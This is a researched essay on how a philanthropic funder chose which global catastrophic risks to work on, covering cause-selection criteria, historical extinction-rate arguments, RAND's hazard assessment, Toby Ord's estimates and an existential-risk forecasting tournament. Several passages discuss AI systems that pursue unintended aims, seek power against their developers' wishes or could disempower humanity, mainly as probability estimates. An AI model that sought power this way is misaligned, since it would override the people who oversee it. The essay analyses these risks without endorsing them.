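# Choosing focus areas among global catastrophic risks: biosecurity, solar geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and artificial intelligence

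## Global catastrophic risks and the funders who choose among them

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm severe enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse or, at the extreme, to cause extinction. The usual candidates include pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and accidents with powerful new technologies. A few charitable funders try to make such disasters less likely or less damaging. None can work seriously on all of these risks, because each has its own experts, institutions and technical literature, and a funder may need years to become familiar with just one field.

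The best-documented case of a funder choosing among global catastrophic risks is Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Between 2014 and 2016, its staff looked at about a dozen of these risks, including biosecurity, solar geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and artificial intelligence (AI), and published much of their reasoning as they went.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

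Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) uses the term for risks that could "change the very long-term trajectory of humanity in a less favorable direction". The possible outcomes range from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards around the world to the collapse of industrial civilisation and human extinction.

Other writers set a threshold in deaths or money. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković put it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the 2008 essay collection they edited on the subject. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) defines the catastrophes as events that "would lead to the deaths of approximately a tenth of the world's population", as quoted by ScienceAlert, or do comparable harm. With more than 8 billion people alive, a tenth is over 800 million, about eighty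 times the lower threshold.

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population, according to *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015). That is at least five times the lower threshold and at most half the higher one. Open Philanthropy's definition depends on whether the pandemic turned history onto a worse path, rather than on the death toll alone, and Beckstead, who worked on these risks for the funder, saw little sign that it did. The table applies the same three tests to the other disasters for which he gave figures.

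| Event | Deaths | Share of world population | Over 10 million deaths? | Over a tenth of humanity? | Worse long-term course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% | Yes | Yes | No clear sign, but it came before modern progress began |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% | Yes | No | No clear sign |
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million | 3–5% | Yes | No | No clear sign |
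| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% | Yes | No | Apparently not, though a different outcome might have done it |

People apply even the numerical thresholds loosely. A HuffPost article on the 2016 report gave the 1918 influenza as an example of a global catastrophe, although by the article's own figure the virus killed at most one person in twenty. Under Open Philanthropy's wording, as Beckstead admitted, whether an event qualifies depends on consequences so distant that they are very hard to predict.

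A stricter term, existential risk, covers threats of extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, held that a funder who cares about the distant future should work almost entirely on preventing extinction, because humanity would recover from anything less. Beckstead disagreed, arguing that disasters that kill hundreds of millions are far more likely than disasters that kill everybody, with AI as a possible exception, and that civilisation might never fully recover from them. If the lesser disaster is fifty times as likely as the greater, a one-in-fifty chance of never fully recovering from it makes the two equally threatening to humanity's long-term future.

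Nobody knows how likely civilization would be to recover from a global catastrophe. Beckstead's case for doubting recovery was that historians disagree about what started the progress of the last few centuries, and that no event since it began has killed even a tenth of humanity. This is enough to show that recovery is not certain, but it is rather thin support for any particular probability. The argument still keeps geomagnetic storms on the list, because it is hard to see how one could kill everybody, but civilization might not recover from one.

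### The four risks

Biosecurity is the work of preventing and containing pandemics, whether they arise in nature, escape from a laboratory or come from a weapon. In a June 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger thought natural pandemics were the greatest current threat and expected that new biotechnology could bring greater ones later, including engineered pandemics, caused by pathogens that people have modified or made.

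Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be a cheap and fast response if climate change turns out much worse than expected. But it is also dangerous, since even a small country might be able to afford it alone and could start a conflict by using it.

In a geomagnetic storm, an eruption from the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through power lines and transformers. The fear is that a storm could black out a large region for months or years, though as of 2014, published estimates of the damage from a rare storm varied widely.

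The risks from AI come from systems that might outperform people at most intellectual work. People could misuse such a system, or it could pursue aims its developers did not intend, a failure called misalignment.

### Why these risks might suit philanthropy

Governments and insurers provide most of the world's protection against disaster, but Berger argued that they have weak incentives to guard against global catastrophes. Much of the benefit would go to people not yet born, who cannot hold anyone to account, and the rest would be spread thinly over everyone now alive. Residents of a town that needs a flood barrier will demand one and notice if it fails, but no comparable group exists to demand a slightly lower chance of a worldwide pandemic.

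Another reason applies to new technologies. Coefficient Giving (2025) pointed out that leading AI and biotechnology companies benefit from faster progress almost immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on others. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind them.

Psychology adds to the neglect. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) gave three reasons why societies mismanage rare catastrophes. People underrate dangers of which they can recall no example. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The threat of punishment also deters less when the disaster might destroy the courts and governments that would impose it. Wiener observed that experts worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers that have recently been in the news.

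Foundations have no voters or customers to satisfy in the short term. The political theorist Rob Reich, whom Berger cited, has argued that this makes philanthropy unusually well suited to long-term work. The first funder to address a serious risk that everyone else has overlooked may also find easy and valuable things to do.

Others may be ignoring a risk because it does not deserve attention, and Berger conceded that the lack of interest proves nothing by itself. The neglect is also uneven. The US government spent around $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, while foundations gave the field very little. Missing incentives are therefore a reason to look at these risks, but a funder still has to check each one.

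### Why they suit it badly

Humanity has little experience with global catastrophes and may have to get its response right the first time. Berger expected that, with so little feedback, a funder would struggle to know whether it was making any difference.

A funder can learn little about whether its grant worked from years without a catastrophe. Suppose a grant halves the yearly chance of some catastrophe, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, which would be an extraordinary success. Over twenty years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 82 per cent without the grant and about 90 per cent with it. The funder should expect no catastrophe either way, and twenty years without one would raise the odds that the grant worked by a factor of only about 1.1.

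Results are easier to measure for lead poisoning, another of the funder's causes. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the food safety authority took action, and a follow-up study found that lead levels in people's blood had dropped by roughly 30 per cent. No comparable test exists for the probability of bioterrorism. Coefficient Giving reported that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less illuminating for goals of this sort, and that its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. That seems reasonable, but a grantee can meet every intermediate goal without reducing the risk.

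Philanthropy is poor at correcting such mistakes even in easier fields. A foundation that accomplishes nothing isn't forced to close the way an unprofitable company eventually is, so it can carry on for as long as it has money.

Wiener instead argued that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty as such, is the best reason to take precautions in advance, because a society that waits to learn from the first disaster may not get a second chance. He also warned that careless precaution can misplace priorities or replace one catastrophic risk with another. The second mistake is an obvious danger with solar geoengineering.

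Berger tentatively favored getting involved. He judged that the size of these risks and the shortage of other funders outweighed the low odds of making measurable progress, and he said closer study of particular risks might change his mind.

### Importance, neglectedness, tractability and urgency

Berger weighed the risks using three criteria that Open Philanthropy applies to every cause. The funder treats them as stand-ins for how much good its money will do, and they combine in a simple formula for the value of an extra dollar.

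*Importance* is a risk's expected harm, its likelihood multiplied by its severity. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 80 million people has an expected toll of 80,000 deaths a year, even though in nearly every year it kills nobody. Severity can include the loss of future generations, in which case importance depends a good deal on how much weight a funder gives them. Berger put the expected toll of natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, at perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year, which looks minor beside the toll of ordinary diseases.

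*Neglectedness* is how little money and work a problem already receives. The early documents use the opposite term, crowdedness. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the example of cancer, which kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Other things being equal, an additional dollar should do more good in tuberculosis research.

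*Tractability* is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort would remove. Doubling the work on one risk might cut it by a tenth but barely reduce another. Berger suspected that large volcanic eruptions, which nobody can prevent, were in the second group. Tractability is the hardest criterion to judge in advance. Coefficient Giving now gives it somewhat less weight than in its early years, and gives importance more, because it has found that a cause that seems to be making no progress in its second year may start to make some in its fifth.

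*Urgency* is how much is lost by funding later instead of now. It is not on the funder's official list, but it still affected the decision. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky argued for starting soon in the best causes, partly because he expected his organisation's money to make less of a difference in later years, as more philanthropists with similar methods arrived.

### The funder and its investigations

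Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good for the money, and later ran Open Philanthropy. In 2011, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz asked GiveWell for advice while setting up their foundation, Good Ventures. This led to a joint project, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By mid-2025 it had directed over $4 billion in grants.

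Most of that money came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff" for the foundation, and gives its growing work with other donors as a main reason for the name change. So in 2014 the organisation was, in practice, deciding how to spend one couple's fortune when it chose which catastrophic risks to work on.

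According to the same account, the record is so full because in the early years the staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, a habit they gave up as the organisation grew. The record still has gaps, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a March 2015 update that it had finished many investigations without writing them up. Nearly all of the documents also come from the people who made the choice.

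They chose among causes rather than single charities or projects. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, defined a cause as a set of problems whose specialists tend to deal with one another and need overlapping knowledge. He had found it hard to judge a project without knowing its field, including who else was funding what. He had also come to think that good projects often appear only after a funder commits to a field, so a shortage of proposals does not show that money would be useless there. The funder's focus areas are its highest-priority causes. In 2014, a serious commitment to a cause meant having at least one staff member spend much of their time on it for several years and being ready to give $5 million to $30 million a year.

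To get from a long list to a few commitments of that size, the staff studied causes at increasing depth:

- A *shallow investigation* took about 20 hours in the simplest cases. It asked what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. The one on global catastrophic risks in general rested mainly on conversations with two people, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, together with documents that the staff had received.
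- A *medium-depth investigation* involved many more conversations and a thorough reading of the research, and sometimes a few small "learning grants". At the end of it, Open Philanthropy wanted a tentative answer on whether the field held enough good opportunities to justify looking for a specialist to run a programme.
- A *deep investigation* was one "headed toward major giving recommendations", in the words of Karnofsky, in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*. Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, expected these to include grants from early on, because giving money away was itself a way to learn about a field.

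The process led Karnofsky to announce in April 2016 that AI would be a major priority for the year and that biosecurity, as a focus area, should receive at least $10 million in grants. He did not plan to prioritise any other global catastrophic risk. Solar geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, which had ranked level with AI a year earlier, might receive an occasional one-off grant at most.

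## Drawing up the list of risks and making the first cut

A funder starts with a list of candidate risks, studies each one briefly and discards most of them. Open Philanthropy's list was still unfinished when Berger described it in June 2014. The staff had published shallow investigations of climate change, near-Earth asteroids, large volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and geomagnetic storms. They had looked more closely at solar geoengineering and were preparing a write-up on AI. Beckstead had studied shelters that might help survivors rebuild after a disaster. The staff still hoped to study nanotechnology, the ecological dangers of synthetic biology and the governance of new technologies in general, but Berger warned that they might choose their priorities before doing so.

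The staff built the list from causes that looked promising, not from a complete inventory of possible disasters. They often picked a cause because they suspected that other philanthropists were overlooking it, or because someone they knew had suggested a specific idea.

The studies were also brief. *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013) drew on a few documents and on conversations with the volcanologist Stephen Sparks and with Sean Brocklebank, an economist who supported GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged that they had not checked the eruption frequencies thoroughly. Such brief research is acceptable for deciding what to study next, but a cause rejected at this stage may not be reconsidered for years.

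### What humanity's survival shows about natural risks

Berger had a general argument for worrying less about natural risks than about anthropogenic (human-caused) ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If natural disasters had given it a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving all thirty periods would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Since humanity did survive, the true risk is probably lower. Atomic weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, so no comparable record exists for them.

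The 4 per cent is the chance that humanity would have survived if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high, and on its own it is fairly modest evidence. But Berger's argument is stronger than his example suggests. A 10 per cent risk every 10,000 years is only about 0.1 per cent per century, and he was looking for dangers of roughly 1 per cent or more over the next 50 to 100 years. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 per cent per century, humanity's chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been about 1 in 12 trillion.

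Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) formalized the argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving for *t* years e^(−μt), and asked which rates fit humanity's record of surviving at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is about one in a million at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, and one in ten at 1 in 87,000. They therefore treated the higher rate as a nearly certain upper limit and the lower as a likely one. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

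One objection is that anyone who studies their own species' past will find that it survived, however dangerous that past was, because an extinct species has no scientists. For this reason, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, warned against inferring safety from survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that relying on observed frequencies leads people to systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

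Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years but needed a million years to develop science, a few lucky ones would still develop it. Nearly all of those would have done so unusually fast, so their scientists would look back on a record of a thousand years or so. Humanity's record of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence against an extinction rate that high. In their simplest model, allowing for this kind of selection raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

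The reply fails if science always takes a fixed and very long time to develop, because every species with scientists would have a long record of survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also checked their limits against the extinction rates of other mammals, whose survival is largely unrelated to whether human scientists exist. The highest estimate they cited was about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, well within the limits. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, went further and rejected the claim that the historical record is biased in this way.

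A more serious limitation for a funder is that the survival record covers only extinction. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past 2 million years, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Those people did not farm, so their survival is weak evidence about what a similar eruption would do to 8 billion people who depend on farming.

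The limits also hold only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that natural disease would pose a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction only if modern conditions had multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. Geomagnetic storms are an even clearer case, because people lived through them for hundreds of thousands of years without a power grid. Berger acknowledged that modern infrastructure could make some natural risks unprecedented, and he kept the credibility of the storm estimates on his list of open questions.

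### Asteroids, volcanoes and antibiotic resistance

Asteroids were the easiest candidate to drop. Berger cited a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which put the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, and of a "possible global catastrophe" at 1 in 700,000. NASA had tracked all the asteroids in the larger class and 93 per cent of those in the smaller, and none was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining risk, from the untracked 7 per cent, was about 1 in 100,000 over a century (100 × 1/700,000 × 0.07). Comets, which are harder to detect, might add a similar amount.

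The case against volcanoes was weaker. Berger believed that eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures happen at most once every 10,000 years, a chance of up to 1 per cent per century. That is up to a thousand times the remaining asteroid risk and close to his threshold, although such an eruption would not necessarily change the course of civilisation. He marked volcanoes down mainly on tractability, because nobody can prevent an eruption and predictions are poor.

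It may still be possible to prepare for the biggest eruptions. Brocklebank told the funder's staff that they might give years of warning, enough time to build up food stocks and plan different crops for a world 5 to 15°C colder for several years. Sparks thought that somewhat smaller eruptions, which disrupt the whole world every few hundred years, deserved particular attention, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversation. One of these was the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which Coefficient Giving linked to crop failures as far away as New England. The first cut concentrated on the rarest eruptions, so it may have missed the more useful target. *Introducing: the Global Volcano Risk Alliance charity* later described volcanic risk as having received almost no philanthropic attention.

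Antibiotic resistance missed the cut because Berger did not expect it to threaten civilisation, even though bacteria were evolving resistance faster than companies were developing new drugs. Humanity had managed without antibiotics until about 1940, and had made most of its progress against infectious disease by then. He also expected others to act as the problem grew, and Open Philanthropy had found that the US government was already devoting significant resources to it.

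This judgement was about whether resistance belonged in the category, and had little to do with how many people it kills. The same funder returned to resistance as an ordinary health problem in Coefficient Giving's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), which estimated that people lose about 30 million years of healthy life to resistant bacteria each year. Governments and philanthropists were spending only around $1.2 billion a year on the problem. The funder found the cause promising, especially work to prevent infections and to get effective drugs to patients in poorer countries.

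The original study also left out engineered pathogens, an omission criticised in *Cause Exploration Prize: Antimicrobial Resistance* (2022), an essay that proposed the cause to Open Philanthropy again. Someone who deliberately made a bacterium resistant could combine a familiar health problem with a catastrophic one. A funder can cover that danger under biosecurity, but it may be missed unless someone moves it there.

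### Removing the crowded fields

Nuclear war and climate change could clearly do enough harm to qualify. Berger put nuclear weapons in the same class as his leading candidates for extreme direct harm, but set them aside because the field was more crowded. His rough impression in 2014 was that US philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions from philanthropy. Solar geoengineering stayed on the list because it was a neglected part of the climate field.

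Berger's count left out government money. Had he included it, the billions the US government spent on biosecurity would have made that field look far more crowded than nuclear philanthropy. He argued that governments and foundations have different incentives and constraints, and that a small amount of private money might influence a much larger public budget. That is reasonable, but he applied it unevenly, since he counted NASA's work among the reasons asteroids were crowded. Asteroids would have been ruled out anyway because a catastrophic impact is so unlikely.

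The remaining candidates were biosecurity, solar geoengineering and, more tentatively, AI. Each had little philanthropic funding, and Berger judged that over the next 50 to 100 years each carried a "potentially reasonably high (1%+)" risk of harm extreme enough to alter civilisation's long-term course.

The word "potentially" means that the 1 per cent threshold admits dangers that nobody can show to be small, as well as dangers that are large. Asteroids failed because astronomers had measured the risk and found it small, but nobody could measure the risk from a technology that did not yet exist. The threshold is a sensible way to decide what deserves more study, as long as nobody later mistakes the 1 per cent for an estimate.

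### The list the US government used

Congress drew up a similar list in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks. The agencies turned to RAND, an American research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published research on six hazards. The table compares its conclusions with what Open Philanthropy did with each hazard in 2014.

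| Hazard | Main consequences | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade | First cut in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse; could disempower humanity | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an unknown amount | Kept, tentatively |
| Severe pandemics | Mass illness and death; economic and social disruption | Natural pandemics becoming more likely; little evidence on engineered ones | Increasing | Kept |
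| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, perhaps billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Dropped as crowded |
| Climate change | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Increasing | Dropped as crowded, except solar geoengineering |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation, possibly extinction | About once in 10 million years for objects 3 km across | Constant or decreasing | Dropped |
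| Supervolcanoes | Damaged ecosystems, then deaths and social instability | About once in 15,000 years | Constant | Dropped |

Willis and colleagues found the same divide as Berger between natural and human-caused risks. The two natural hazards were stable or shrinking, while human activity was increasing the others. Willis and colleagues were less sure about pandemics than the table suggests, because better vaccines, detection and treatment might offset the growing hazard.

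They also judged the quality of the evidence, which was relatively strong for asteroids and natural pandemics but poor for engineered pandemics and AI systems with aims of their own. The two hazards that Open Philanthropy eventually chose therefore include some of the risks that researchers know least about. Evidence from the past can do little to confirm that choice, though this does not make it wrong.

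Willis and colleagues declined to rank the six hazards by probability. They argued that the evidence was too sparse, and the processes behind the hazards so different that a single scale would be more misleading than useful. A government can do without a ranking because it has to prepare for all six anyway. But a funder that can support only two or three causes has to compare them, and expert probability estimates, though flawed, are one of the few tools available.

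Congress had set the main contents of the RAND list in advance, so the list can't be used to check whether Open Philanthropy overlooked a risk. Its six risks don't include geomagnetic storms or solar geoengineering, two of the four that Open Philanthropy compared most closely. The RAND assessment uses geomagnetic storms only as a worked example of how to manage a risk. It discusses solar geoengineering mainly as a possible response to climate change, with a brief warning that it might create risks of its own.

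### How the first cut can go wrong

The figure for nuclear funding soon went out of date. The MacArthur Foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades when it began a new programme in 2015, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It spent another $100 million by 2020, or about $17 million a year, a large share of the field's total funding, which was in the tens of millions. At the end of 2020 it decided to leave the field, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. A final $30 million supported its grantees through 2023.

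Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected MacArthur's exit from nuclear security to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even with new funders, and called the field highly neglected. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security was having the hardest time of the fields the foundation was leaving.

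The field had tens of millions of dollars, so a gap of $5 million left most of its funding in place. But Berger had cited crowding as the reason for preferring other risks to nuclear weapons, so MacArthur's exit was reason enough to count the money again. MacArthur's experience also raised a doubt about tractability. An outside evaluation in 2020 found that its grantees had produced useful policy proposals and kept talks between governments open, but found no clear path to the programme's main goal, a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

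The choice of advisers is harder to correct than an old budget figure. Berger reported that most of the people he could find who compared global catastrophic risks had connections to effective altruism, a community with strong ties to his own organisation. Many of his conversations with them were informal and left no public record. If people in that community shared a blind spot, the funder could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

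Later research partly shares this problem. In their *Author Correction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall listed Open Philanthropy among the funders of their work on extinction rates and thanked Carl Shulman, one of the advisers the funder had consulted by 2014. Anyone can check their arithmetic, so this is no reason to reject the result. Shared connections matter more for judgements that nobody can check that way, such as which risks to list. Berger said he had low confidence in his ranking and planned to seek more critical views before the final choice.

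## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is and how bad it would be

Berger's 1 per cent threshold was good enough for a first cut. To rank the remaining risks, a funder needs better estimates of how likely each catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. Some hazards have a record of past events to count, but for others, above all AI, estimates are mostly opinion, however carefully collected.

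### Counting past disasters

Estimates of how often a catastrophe happens are most reliable when the record is long and the causes have not changed. Asteroid impacts come close to meeting both conditions. Estimates for the largest volcanic eruptions are less reliable, since they differ by several orders of magnitude, as Berger noted.

A shorter historical record leaves more room for disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that, by the end of the century, a natural disease would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that their teams put the historical rate at 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they counted. That range implies a chance of 8 to 32 per cent. The most commonly chosen rate implied 20 to 24 per cent, but most participants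 then lowered their estimates, usually because of modern medicine. The specialists' final median was 8.1 per cent, roughly a third of the figure implied by that rate, and the generalists' was 3.6 per cent, roughly a sixth.

A short record without disasters is weak evidence of how likely they are. If the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war had been 3.7 per cent since 1945, the world would still have had about a 1-in-20 chance of getting through eighty years without one. Researchers therefore look at near misses too. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an estimate of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, a twenty-five-fold range, for a US-Russian nuclear war that starts with something like the Cuban missile crisis. Where many smaller events exist, as with geomagnetic storms, researchers can use extreme value statistics to estimate how likely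 rarer, larger ones are, provided that the same process produces both.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

An unprecedented disaster has no historical frequency, but an analyst can estimate its probability by breaking it into steps, estimating the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiplying those chances.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
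| A severe geomagnetic storm strikes this century | 40% | 40% |
| It blacks out a continent for months | 10% | 4% |
| The blackout causes political breakdown | 10% | 0.4% |
| The breakdown leads to a global catastrophe | 5% | 0.02% |

No single step looks absurdly unlikely, but the product of their probabilities is 1 in 5,000. Errors multiply too, so doubling each of the last three figures would make the answer eight times as large.

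The 1 in 5,000 also covers only this route to catastrophe. A long blackout might wreck the world's food trade even without a political breakdown. Suppose a long blackout without a breakdown has a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. This second route adds 4% × 90% × 1%, or 0.036 per cent, which is more than the first route's 0.02 per cent. The total is now about 1 in 1,800. An analyst who considers only one route will get too low a figure, even if every number used for it is right.

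The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a similar chain for AI, with deployment in place of the blackout. Hadshar's overview of the tournament's AI forecasts lists his first four steps. He gave a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people could affordably build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans in important fields. He gave an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to deploy them, and a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones. He gave a 65 per cent chance that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars. Multiplied together, these give about 14 per cent. He first put the chance of a full existential catastrophe at 5 per cent, and later at more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith was studying AI that seeks power against its makers'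 wishes, so the chain leaves out people who deliberately misuse AI.

### Toby Ord's estimates

Many people in this field start from the figures that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* (2020). They are his personal judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years:

- AI whose aims conflict with humanity's: 1 in 10
- engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
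- nuclear war: 1 in 1,000
- climate change: 1 in 1,000
- natural pandemics: 1 in 10,000
- all risks together: 1 in 6

The figure for AI is the product of only two estimates, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The nuclear figure looks low because Ord counted only disasters that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent, but expected humanity to recover from nearly all such wars.

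Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He also couldn't tell whether the 1 in 10 for AI covered misuse, or only systems that pursue aims of their own. This matters to a funder because work on one may do little about the other. Ord also assumed that humanity will take the risks seriously and act. He thought the total would be about twice as high without that response, so a funder who takes his figures as the risk if nobody acts will underestimate it.

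In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, while the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers. His earlier estimates were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much.

Ord gave two reasons for the improvement on climate. First, humanity had cut its emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the danger. Of the two, only this is the kind of improvement a funder can take credit for. Second, scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which meant that the worst cases had been less likely all along.

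### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Asking more people gives some protection against one person's mistakes, but their answers can differ greatly. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of the question also affects the answers. In one survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude.

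The Forecasting Research Institute tried to produce better estimates with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

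The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts are specialists in the risk concerned, except in the last row, which combines experts from all the fields.

| Risk | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
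|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The two groups nearly agree on natural disease, the only risk in the table with a long history. Their estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen will wipe out humanity differ a hundredfold, but this is weak evidence of a real split between the professions because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The organisers also kept the questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of the main debate because they feared participants would produce dangerous ideas, so neither side had a chance to persuade the other.

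Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of discussion barely moved either side of the disagreement about AI. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was.

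There are more mundane explanations too. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of hasty notes and slow replies, and one reader noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore not a random sample of their professions, and some came from the same community that had advised Open Philanthropy.

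Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive did not explain the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high. Sceptics doubted that an AI system could kill people in remote places or would bother to, and they expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Their opponents answered that companies would hand over control because doing so was efficient, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

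The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group estimated a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics estimated 0.12 per cent. Neither group changed its estimate much, and answering one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

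### How accurate the forecasters were

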